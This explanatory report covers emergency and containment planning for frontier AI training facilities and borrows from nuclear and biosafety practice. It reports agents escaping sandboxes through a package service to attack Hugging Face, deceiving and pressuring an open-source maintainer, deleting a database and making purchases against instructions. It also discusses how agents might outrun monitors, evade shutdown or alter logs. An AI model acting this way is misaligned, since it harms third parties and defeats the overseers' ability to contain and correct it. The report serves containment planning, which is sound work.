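# Emergency response and containment planning for frontier AI training facilities

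## What a frontier AI training facility is, and what counts as an emergency there

Emergency planning for frontier AI training facilities sets out what a developer and the authorities around it will do if something goes badly wrong with an advanced AI model during training or testing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A frontier training facility is the computing cluster or clusters where such a company trains and tests its most capable models, together with the staff and systems that run them. Emergency planning is closely tied to containment, which means the measures that keep a model, its weights and its actions within set limits and stop an escape from spreading. Both became pressing in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke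 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot".

### Inside the facility

A facility's core hardware is its accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs that do many of the calculations for training at once. Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites from satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run specialized AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and stand near each other (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb). The largest can draw as much power as a city; San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity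 for computing hardware in November 2026, and Colossus 2 second, with about 946. Epoch AI expects roughly four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

A single training run need not fill such a site. Operators can run many workloads at once or divide the hardware among customers, and the owner of the buildings may not be the developer of the model. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. This division matters more to an emergency planner than the site's power capacity, because the people who can cut the power may work for a different company from the people who understand what the model is doing.

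The output of all this hardware is small. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy can run the model. During a run, the training software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which work can resume after a fault. The storage system therefore holds many versions of the model, some of them untested. Developers seldom publish model sizes, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

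Fast internal networks connect the accelerators, and the facility also has the ordinary services of any large computing operation, such as storage, login systems and software libraries. When a model in training or testing has to run code, it does so in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what the code can do and reach. The degree of isolation varies. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack describes sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internally hosted service for software packages. Some could also fetch web content through a controlled cache, and the rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. These connections exist because some tasks need them, but any of them could also give a model a way out of the sandbox.

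A facility also includes the people who can stop a run. Under the arrangements OpenAI set out after the attack, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. More senior people are supposed to decide whether to start or resume a run. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, issued ten voluntary practices for such facilities in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. According to the National Law Review, the practices call for a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments begin, though one assessment can cover several runs. They also call for work to start or resume only when leadership is satisfied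 with the risk.

### Why the hazard comes before release

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Someone could steal the model at this stage, but it has no tools, so it cannot do anything by itself.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Many of the tasks are practical (repair this program, complete this spreadsheet), so the developer gives the model a command line, a browser or a way to install software. A model that can use tools to take actions, often over many steps, is called an agent. At this stage, many copies of an unfinished model act on real computers at once, and a grader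 that checks only results will also reward results achieved in unintended ways.

Testing adds another hazard because developers switch off some of a model's protections to find out the most it can do, so the model attempts its most dangerous tasks when it is least restrained. They do this because testing a restrained model would reveal little about what someone could do with the same model unrestrained. The evaluation behind the July attack, for example, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products.

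After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model in the same evaluation would compromise systems outside its task. With the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, the rate could fall below one percent of the rate under the lighter research setup. These results call for some caution because they come from the company's own preliminary experiments, run with hindsight. Still, they suggest that a model's good behavior in the released product is weak evidence of how it will behave in the laboratory. A rule that applies only at release would also not have helped in July, because the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agencies' practices accordingly focus mainly on models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards, as gHale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*.

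### Three kinds of emergency

The most familiar emergency by now is an agent that acts outside its limits. It reaches a network it should not, uses a password it was not given, or contacts people outside the test. Because a developer runs many agents at once, responders have to assume that others have found the same opening and that stopping the one they noticed may not be enough.

An intruder or an employee may also steal the weights, or an agent may copy them out of the facility. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to pay particular attention to channels that would allow such copying. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the two-terabyte model imagined above would take about 27 minutes to transfer at full speed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface something worrying, so the transfer could finish before staff are notified. The changes OpenAI lists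 include tight limits on outbound connections and alarms on traffic volume, which give staff some more time to respond. Once a copy is outside, the facility's operators can't shut it down, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did.

The remaining kind of emergency begins when a test shows that a training run has produced a capability for which the existing safeguards are too weak, even though nothing has broken. OpenAI announced such a result on September 1, 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) places the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own safety framework, which means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that no model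 had reached this level before, though the finding itself is OpenAI's. OpenAI says the designation calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Safeguards are needed during development because weights with that capability are already in storage when the test is run, which makes both theft and an agent's escape more dangerous.

Fires and power cuts matter here only where they disable containment. A blackout that stops the accelerators also stops the agents, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes deliberately shutting down power infrastructure among the measures for the most serious class of incident. A partial failure is harder to deal with, because if the monitoring system or the network gateway goes down while the accelerators run on backup power, the agents keep working with nobody watching them.

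### Near misses, control incidents and loss of control

Emergencies of the same kind can differ enormously in severity, and three terms help to distinguish them. Two come from the US agencies, which write "SI" for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate with the AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents that target a computer system or its data. Unauthorized payments or movements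 of physical machinery would qualify as control incidents even if no hacking were involved.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a fairly mild control incident in July 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these results don't show how often commercial products misbehave. The Hugging Face attack was also a control incident, but a far worse one. The agencies ask operators to score severity but have put off work on their own scale, so for now each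 developer decides what separates a mild incident from a severe one.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. It is easy to ignore because it does almost no harm when it happens. On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. After long reasoning, it tried and failed to reach the internet through the internal package service. This seems better classed as a near miss than an incident because the barrier held, although the agent had plainly left its task. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet through the same service. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) draws on the company's technical report to describe several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

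The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, reserves the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. His examples are hypothetical. In one, a system under containment has left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restarts when people relax their measures. The July attack does not meet this standard, because OpenAI could still stop the runs and quarantine the weights once it understood what was happening. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, uses a broader definition that includes any failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The July attack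 arguably meets this definition. The narrower definition is more useful for planning because it marks the point at which a developer can no longer end the emergency by its own ordinary means.

The agencies' terms do not cover all three kinds of emergency. It is a control incident if an agent copies out its own weights without being instructed to, and a cybersecurity incident if a person steals them, but a dangerous test result like Astra's is neither. A plan that responds only to "control incidents" would therefore miss both theft and dangerous test results.

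### Planning for the failure of prevention

Measures to prevent these emergencies include sandboxes, narrow permissions, guarded storage and training that teaches a model to stay within its task. Emergency planning assumes that prevention has failed. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which says that prudent planning should keep the damage small if systems fail. Research on such planning has lagged. Gruetzemacher finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.

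Emergency planners, unlike designers of preventive measures, cannot assume that the network controls work. They must ask whether the stop command would still arrive if agents had taken over the system that carries it. This is a reasonable concern, since agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July. However, Gruetzemacher points out that where regaining control would be impossible, no response plan helps, and only measures taken beforehand can.

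Stopping is also expensive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use internet-capable tools, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It reports that this came at great cost and delayed its research. People who have to decide in the middle of the night whether to accept such losses will hesitate, and a plan exists largely to settle that decision beforehand.

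An emergency plan for a frontier AI training facility has to answer four questions. The first is how bad an emergency could get, which determines how drastic a response is justified and how much harm from a false alarm is tolerable. The second is how an emergency would happen. A facility has more possible failures than any team can rehearse, so planners need to know which chains of failure carry most of the risk.

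Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. When OpenAI published its technical report a year later, it was still developing severity-based triggers and clarifying who may pause or terminate what. A response may also have to start without a person. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. OpenAI is building a mechanism that would end an evaluation if the paged staff do not answer.

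In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that detecting warning signs depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators.

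## How nuclear plants and biological laboratories set emergency and containment requirements

Operators of nuclear power plants have had to submit their emergency plans to outsiders for more than forty years. Before licensing a plant, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that the operator and local authorities can protect people nearby. The requirements for biological laboratories deal mainly with containing hazards and much less with responding to a release. AI developers and researchers have borrowed from both approaches.

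### Where the 10-mile and 50-mile zones came from

In 1976 state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. The possible answers ranged from no planning at all, because a serious release is unlikely, to planning for the worst physically possible accident, however remote. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied the question for two years. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), better known as NUREG-0396, explains that the task force did not name a single accident because each could have different consequences. The task force considered a spectrum of accidents and asked how far from the plant advance planning would be useful.

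The task force considered other bases for emergency planning. It decided against a comparison with the risks of other hazards because that would have meant deciding what risk is acceptable, which it thought was not its job. It rejected a probability cut-off because society already tolerated much more likely disasters without specific plans, and a cost-effectiveness test because nobody could put a dollar value on a plan's benefits before an accident. It therefore based planning on consequences, with probability as a check, and called radiological emergency planning "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

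The EPA had proposed Protective Action Guides, the doses at which protective action becomes worthwhile, of 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) If the dose that people would receive without protection exceeds the guide, the authorities should shelter or evacuate them. The guides do not define an acceptable dose, and a plan is not meant to guarantee that everyone stays below them.

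The calculation started with a large loss of cooling water, an accident that plant designers already had to analyze, and used deliberately harsh assumptions. In this scenario, all the noble gases and half the radioactive iodine in the core escape into the containment building, which leaks at a set rate. Systems meant to reduce the release work badly or not at all, and the weather is so unfavorable that doses would be lower 95 percent of the time. Even so, doses beyond 10 miles would not exceed the higher guide values at any site in the study, and at over 70 percent of plants they would not exceed the lower values either.

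Distance does most of the work in this result. For unfavorable weather, the task force approximated the dose *D* at distance *r* as

*D(r) = D₀ × (r/r₀)^(−1.5)*

where *D₀* is the dose at the plant's boundary and *r₀* is the distance to that boundary. A plant that only just met the siting limit of 25 rem at a boundary one mile out would give about 2.2 rem at 5 miles and 0.8 rem at 10.

The case for a 10-mile radius is less clear-cut for core meltdowns. If the molten core melts through the containment floor, the release is of the order of thousands of curies, and doses beyond about 10 miles generally stay below the protective action guides. If the containment bursts, hundreds of millions of curies can go straight into the air, and some people beyond 10 miles could receive doses above the guides. For core meltdowns, Collins and colleagues claimed only that sheltering or evacuating people within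 about 10 miles would prevent many early injuries and deaths, and that officials could extend those actions outward as the response proceeded. The 10-mile radius is therefore a judgment about where preparation helps most.

The 50-mile zone is for protecting food and water. Cows graze over large areas and pass iodine into their milk, so a given concentration of iodine-131 in the air can lead to a thyroid dose about 300 times larger through milk than through breathing. The task force expected a new guide of 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid, and under its assumptions doses could exceed that level out to nearly 50 miles. Beyond that, wind shifts and particle settling would limit the contamination. The zone's size also depended on the chosen threshold, since about 25 miles would have been enough under the older guide of 10 rem.

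The task force considered probability only after that. It took a federal estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and judged that fewer than 30 percent of melts would cause high exposures outside the zones. US plants would soon have accumulated 500 reactor-years, so the chance of having to act beyond the zones over that period was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 500, or roughly 1 percent. The task force warned that the uncertainty was large. About three months after the report came out, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The containment held and doses off the site were small, so the accident did not contradict the zones, but it showed that an improbable event can happen soon. The NRC wrote both zones into its regulations in 1980.

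The task force's requirements were fairly cheap to meet. It wanted officials to know who would act, how to reach them and what they would do first, since a major release might begin half an hour after the first failure and the plume might cover 10 miles within one to four hours. It did not call for fallout shelters, stockpiles of protective clothing for the public or public participation in exercises. Later modeling supports formal planning. NRC researchers simulated accidents at two representative plant sites, and in every analysis the population received a lower total dose under a formal plan than under an improvised response.

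### Zones that scale with the reactor

A 10-mile emergency planning zone suits a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. Developers of small reactors argued that a plant with much less fuel should not need the same zone. The US regulator approved a method for calculating the zone's size from NuScale, a US developer. According to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*, the zone around a proposed NuScale plant could end at the site boundary and still protect the public as well as the 10-mile zone does around existing plants.

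NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) made this a general option, now section 50.160 of the federal nuclear regulations. Applicants who choose it calculate their own zone, which is the area where the projected public dose exceeds 1 rem over the 96 hours after a release and where people would need prompt protective measures decided in advance. The calculation accounts for the likelihood of accidents, the size and timing of the release, and the weather. If the zone stays within the site boundary, the operator does not need the traditional offsite plan. In exchange, according to NRC's *Emergency Preparedness*, operators must demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises and analyze any hazard at a neighboring facility that could interfere with their emergency plans.

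When the NRC first proposed the rule, critics, including some regulators, worried about smaller zones, Utility Dive reported. The worry has some merit because an optimistic estimate of accident probability could now shrink a zone. Section 50.160 includes probability in the calculation of the zone's size, often for designs that have never run, whereas in 1978 probability was only a check on a distance based on consequences.

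After a May 2025 presidential order required the regulator to revise its regulations wholesale, NRC (2026) proposed on July 1 to extend the option of performance-based emergency planning to all reactor types, with zones to fit each facility's design. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists the aims as faster licensing, more certainty for new designs and the removal of prescriptive language "of lesser safety significance". The rule is not yet final, and on July 13 the government's online copy of the existing regulation, eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, still covered only small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain facilities that do not generate power. NRC chairman Ho Nieh hopes the commission will review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according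 to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### The four emergency classes

A zone determines where people prepare. To decide when to act, operators at every US plant use four emergency classes. The power-loss examples in the table come from NEI 99-01, the nuclear industry's NRC-endorsed guidance on classifying emergencies.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Example: loss of electrical power | Main action |
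|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but no release calls for an offsite response | Offsite power has been out for 15 minutes | Operator notifies state and local authorities and the NRC |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or could do so; any release should be a small fraction of the EPA guides | Only one power source is left for the emergency circuits | Onsite support centers open and specialists report for duty |
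| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; doses should not exceed the guides beyond the site boundary | All offsite and onsite AC power has been out for 15 minutes | Offsite operations center opens; teams measure radiation around the plant |
| General emergency | Core damage is under way or imminent and the containment may fail; doses could exceed the guides off site | The outage is prolonged and operators do not expect to restore power in time | Operator recommends that the public shelter or evacuate |

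The triggers for declaring an emergency are readings and conditions that operators can check from the control room. Many are based on the state of the three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. If the cladding or the cooling system has failed or is in danger of failing, the operator declares an alert. If any two barriers have failed or are in danger of failing, the operator declares a site area emergency. If two have failed and the third has failed or is in danger of failing, the operator declares a general emergency. Operators don't have to work out why a barrier failed before making a declaration, and they don't wait for radiation to be detected off the site.

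Nuclear plant operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of an indication that a trigger has been met, and then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. OpenAI's half-hour targets are looser and cover only the company's own staff.

### Rating a facility by its unmitigated worst case

Regulators also classify facilities before any accident, based on the harm that could occur if the safeguards did nothing. The US Department of Energy does this for its nuclear weapons and research sites. An analyst assesses how much radioactive material a building holds, what form it is in, and what fire or explosion could spread it, assuming that filters and sprinklers provide no protection. A facility is in Hazard Category 1 if significant harm could reach beyond the site, Category 2 if significant harm could reach other parts of the site, and Category 3 if harm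 could occur only close to the source.

Analysts consider safeguards after assigning the building a category, and the category helps determine how rigorous their analysis of the safeguards must be. The order matters because if good filters could lower a building's category, the operator might then face weaker requirements for maintaining those filters.

The NRC is considering a similar test for very small reactors. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that the radiation dose from an accident would stay within 1 rem at the site boundary. The applicant could assume either a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is a conservative bounding case, or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material,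 whatever the accident analysis found.

Regulators can use the same reasoning to relax requirements as a hazard declines. In the Federal Register (2022), the NRC proposed relaxing the rules for closed plants in four stages. One stage begins when the spent fuel has cooled enough that it would take over 10 hours to reach ignition temperature, even if its storage pool lost all its water and the fuel lost no heat. In practice, the fuel would lose some heat, so reaching that temperature should take longer.

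The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standard for nuclear emergencies, GSR Part 7 (2015), sorts the hazards a country must plan for into five categories. The first three classify facilities by the worst harm an accident could cause. Category I covers facilities, such as large power plants, where an accident could cause severe radiation injuries off the site, including accidents the designers did not allow for. At a Category II facility, such as some research reactors, an accident might require people off the site to shelter or evacuate but would not cause them severe radiation injuries. At a Category III facility, such as an industrial irradiation plant, an accident would endanger only people on the site. Category IV covers emergencies that could happen anywhere, such as a transport accident or the theft of a radioactive source. Category V covers land within the emergency planning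 distances of another country's reactor.

### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Biological laboratories set their requirements according to the organism and the work planned with it. The main US guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and requires only an ordinary laboratory and good working habits. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. Staff restrict access and use a ventilated cabinet for procedures that could throw droplets into the air. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows inward through double doors, and staff handle all open cultures in cabinets.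 Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which cause disease that is often fatal and may have no treatment. Staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets in an isolated area.

The required biosafety level depends on the work being done as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised Biosafety Level 2 for routine diagnostic work on patient samples and Level 3 for growing the virus, because growing it produces far more infectious material. Giving an AI model tools similarly raises the hazard.

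Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level, and it required stronger security for the weights and stronger limits on use. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and was to do so before any model reached ASL-3.

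A microbiologist usually knows which organism is in a vial before opening it, but an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the model's capabilities keep changing during training. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation) and at least every three months. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it applied them because it could not rule out the need. Laboratories take the same precaution with an unidentified specimen that might be dangerous.

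Containment can fail when staff misjudge how dangerous the material is. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak that followed infected nine people and killed one. Investigators focused on work done outside high containment with virus that staff believed they had inactivated. A developer would make the same kind of mistake if it underestimated a model's capabilities and so used containment that was too weak.

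### What an AI facility can borrow

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with four other fields and find nuclear energy the most direct parallel, because both technologies are useful and both could cause rare accidents too costly for any industry to compensate. They also cite research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. OpenAI missed or did not act on warning signs before July, which may be a milder version of the same failing.

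The most useful practice to borrow is setting requirements by the consequences of an accident. The 1978 task force could not agree on a single worst accident and had limited confidence in its probability estimates, yet it still produced rules that officials could use. Planners for AI facilities are in much the same position. They could rate a facility by what its model can do without safeguards, which developers already try to measure, and base containment requirements on that rating. A simple quantity limit could back up the rating, as the fuel limit does for microreactors. The EU AI Act already has something similar. Kierans and colleagues note that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

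Regulators do not have to apply power-reactor rules to an unfamiliar type of facility. The NRC sets emergency planning zones for research reactors and fuel plants case by case because their hazards involve different considerations, according to the copy of its regulations on CustomsMobile.

Fixed triggers should transfer well too. An AI facility has nested barriers, such as the sandbox, the internal network and the controls on stored weights. A developer could decide today that losing one barrier is an alert and losing two is a more serious emergency, without knowing how a future model might get through them. Under this scheme, the agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8 could have counted as an unusual event, which someone would have had to report. One weakness is that an agent with administrator access, unlike a reactor core, may be able to change the logs used to monitor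 it. The triggers would have to depend on instruments that the agents cannot reach.

Nuclear emergency drills can be adapted to AI training facilities with little change, because they test people and communications more than reactor physics. US nuclear plants hold a full exercise every two years, and federal evaluators grade the state and local response.

Independent licensing could in principle apply to AI training facilities too, but it only works if the regulator or local authorities can refuse. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was finished in 1984 at a cost of several billion dollars, but county and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never entered commercial operation. Researchers have proposed licenses for AI training runs, but no US developer currently faces that kind of refusal.

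### Where the precedents stop helping

Distance protects people from a reactor release because the plume spreads out and the dose falls as it travels. An agent on the internet does not weaken with distance, and it may reach a computer on another continent more easily than one in the next building. A planning zone around New Carlisle or any other cluster would therefore protect almost nobody from an escaped model. The counterpart to a planning zone, if there is one, is a list of the networks a model can reach, the companies that run them, and the staff at those companies who can be reached at night. The IAEA's Category IV fits stolen weights better than Category I because the emergency could occur anywhere.

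Model weights are also harder to contain because they can be copied. A reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which limits how much can be released, and the material that escapes decays over time. Weights do not decay, and one copy can become a thousand. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they also multiply, which is why biosafety puts so much effort into preventing the first escape. If a pathogen does escape, public health workers can still trace contacts and quarantine them, as they did in Beijing, but a model copied to a private server produces nothing like the symptoms that help reveal an infection.

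An AI agent, unlike a radioactive plume, may also adapt to the emergency response. It might detect a shutdown attempt and evade it, and a published response plan could end up in its training data. Nuclear planners have some experience with intelligent opponents. The NRC tests plant guards with mock attacks by trained teams, and emergency plans have to cover hostile action. AI planners may learn more from these security practices than from evacuation planning, although the mock attackers are human and their skills do not increase sharply from one year to the next, as an AI agent's might.

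Frontier AI facilities also have much less operating experience than nuclear plants. The NRC cited decades of it when proposing more flexible emergency planning zones this year, while AI facilities have only a few months of serious incidents to learn from, in systems that change with every model. For now, the cautious assumptions of 1978 are a better basis for AI requirements than section 50.160, which allows small-reactor companies to calculate their own.

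Kierans and colleagues cite Sayash Kapoor's general objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is that weapons involve centralized control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, while AI does not. They reply that their own comparison is with civilian power stations. That answers the point about arms races, but much of the objection still applies, because a power station also has clear physical constraints and a meltdown is also a discrete event at a known location. The objection rules out copying nuclear distances, doses or accident probabilities. It is a much weaker argument against copying the procedures, because deciding beforehand who declares an emergency, on what evidence and how quickly does not depend on how the hazard spreads.

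## Bounding the worst outcome of a training run and grading the response

The US task force that drew the 10-mile zone in 1978 worked out how far a harmful dose could travel if nearly everything went wrong. A developer about to train a frontier model needs a comparable estimate of the worst harm the run could cause. Engineers call this a bounding analysis. They choose harsh assumptions so that the real outcome should not exceed the estimate, and accept that the estimate will usually be too high. The developer can then decide how strong the containment must be and which emergency measures are worth their cost.

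### What a developer would have to bound

The worst outcome of a training run depends on what the model can do, what it can reach, what its operators permit it to do, how many copies run at once, and how long they can act before someone stops them.

Capability comes first because the other factors don't matter if the model lacks the ability to cause the outcome. For example, a model that cannot find unknown software flaws will not use one to leave its sandbox, however many attempts it gets.

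An agent's reach covers every machine, account and service it could contact, directly or through intermediaries. OpenAI's agents got out in May through an intermediary, a package service, so a list of direct connections would have understated their reach. Passwords and access keys extend an agent's reach further. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one host may not stop an agent that can use many tools and connected services.

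Permissions are rules about which of the reachable things an agent may use, and how. Copies and time then multiply whatever is left. If *N* agents each take *a* actions per second for *T* seconds, and no single action can do more harm than *h*, the total harm *H* satisfies

*H ≤ N × a × T × h*

A thousand agents taking one action per second could take 1.8 million actions in half an hour. If the operator stopped them within a minute, they could take at most 60,000.

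The formula works only for harm that stops when the agents stop. It doesn't cover actions whose effects continue without them, such as releasing code that spreads by itself or sending the weights to an outside computer. A planner has to list those actions separately and aim to prevent even one, because shutting down quickly afterward would not undo it.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behavior, has tried to sort the possible outcomes by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop. Its report *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic cost, which the report used as a stand-in for both severity (how many people suffer and how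 badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

The scheme has three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but can eventually be contained at a high price. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The upper limit for a Deviation is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which is the highest economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to define a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

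None of the 12 scenarios fell below the line. Eight were Bounded and four were Strict. The examples of Deviation came from real events in 2025. A coding agent wiped a production database although it had been told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

The cost estimates are very rough. Stix and colleagues estimated a cost of $3 billion for a scenario in which an AI system steals from financial systems. For one in which a security system locks out administrators and severely slows hospitals and ports, they scaled the damage from two hurricanes up to the whole United States, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For a severe engineered pandemic, they assumed that 25 to 35 percent of humanity would die and valued each life at $50,000, which gave a midpoint of $120 trillion.

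Emergency planners should not use these figures as upper bounds. Stix and colleagues call several of their estimates conservative because they are probably too low, but a conservative upper bound has to err on the high side. For example, one scenario describes decades of economic dislocation, but they set its cost equal to the fall in world output over the first three years of the Great Depression.

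They also give each scenario the same score for severity and persistence, which hides outcomes that are severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. They list such cases for further research. A training facility has to treat the two differently. An attack on a hospital network may end when the agents stop, while a stolen copy of the weights may sit unused for months and still be impossible to recall.

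The degrees are more useful for rating a run before it starts than for classifying an emergency under way. By cost alone, the July attack on Hugging Face would count as a Deviation unless the losses exceeded $1.4 billion, and a response that began only after harm on that scale would come far too late. A developer could ask which degree a run might reach if its software safeguards had no effect, much as the US Department of Energy rates its nuclear buildings.

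### Limiting harm without knowing the model's intentions

Much safety research focuses on what a model can do and tends to do. Stix and colleagues think this approach is not yet ready for practical use. Researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control requires, which smaller skills make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. They also have no agreed method for judging several capabilities in combination.

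The Playbook therefore concentrates on three things outside the model. The deployment context is where a system works and what job it does there. Affordances are the resources it can use to affect the world, such as internet access or a command line. Permissions are its authorizations to use those resources. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both access to the site and permission to post. With access alone, it can only read.

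These limits work the same way whatever has gone wrong. Stix and colleagues expect loss of control to begin with either misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. In either case, an agent without internet access cannot send anything out as long as the barrier holds.

The worked example is an assistant that manages someone's email. The designer first asks how much damage a leak or an error could do, then checks whether the task requires each affordance and permission. The designer removes internet access because the assistant can answer mail without it, and removes permission to delete because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. The designer then narrows the remaining access, so that the assistant can read one folder of files instead of the whole disk, and a calendar that shows only busy and free times.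 The assistant may also need the user's approval before it sends anything.

The same questions apply to a training cluster, which counts as high-stakes under the Playbook because its list includes AI research and development, along with the military and critical infrastructure. The task matters as well as the location, so an agent that repairs practice spreadsheets and one that edits the training software need different limits even if they run on the same machines.

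OpenAI had trained its Operator agent to ask before buying anything, but the agent made a purchase without asking. In a bounding analysis, a developer should count a permission as a limit only if a separate system enforces it, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

### Bounds from capability and bounds from circumstance

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do some harmful thing even with good tools and plenty of time, which is a bound from capability. The developer can also argue that the model might be able to do it but lacks the access or the time. This is a bound from circumstance, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

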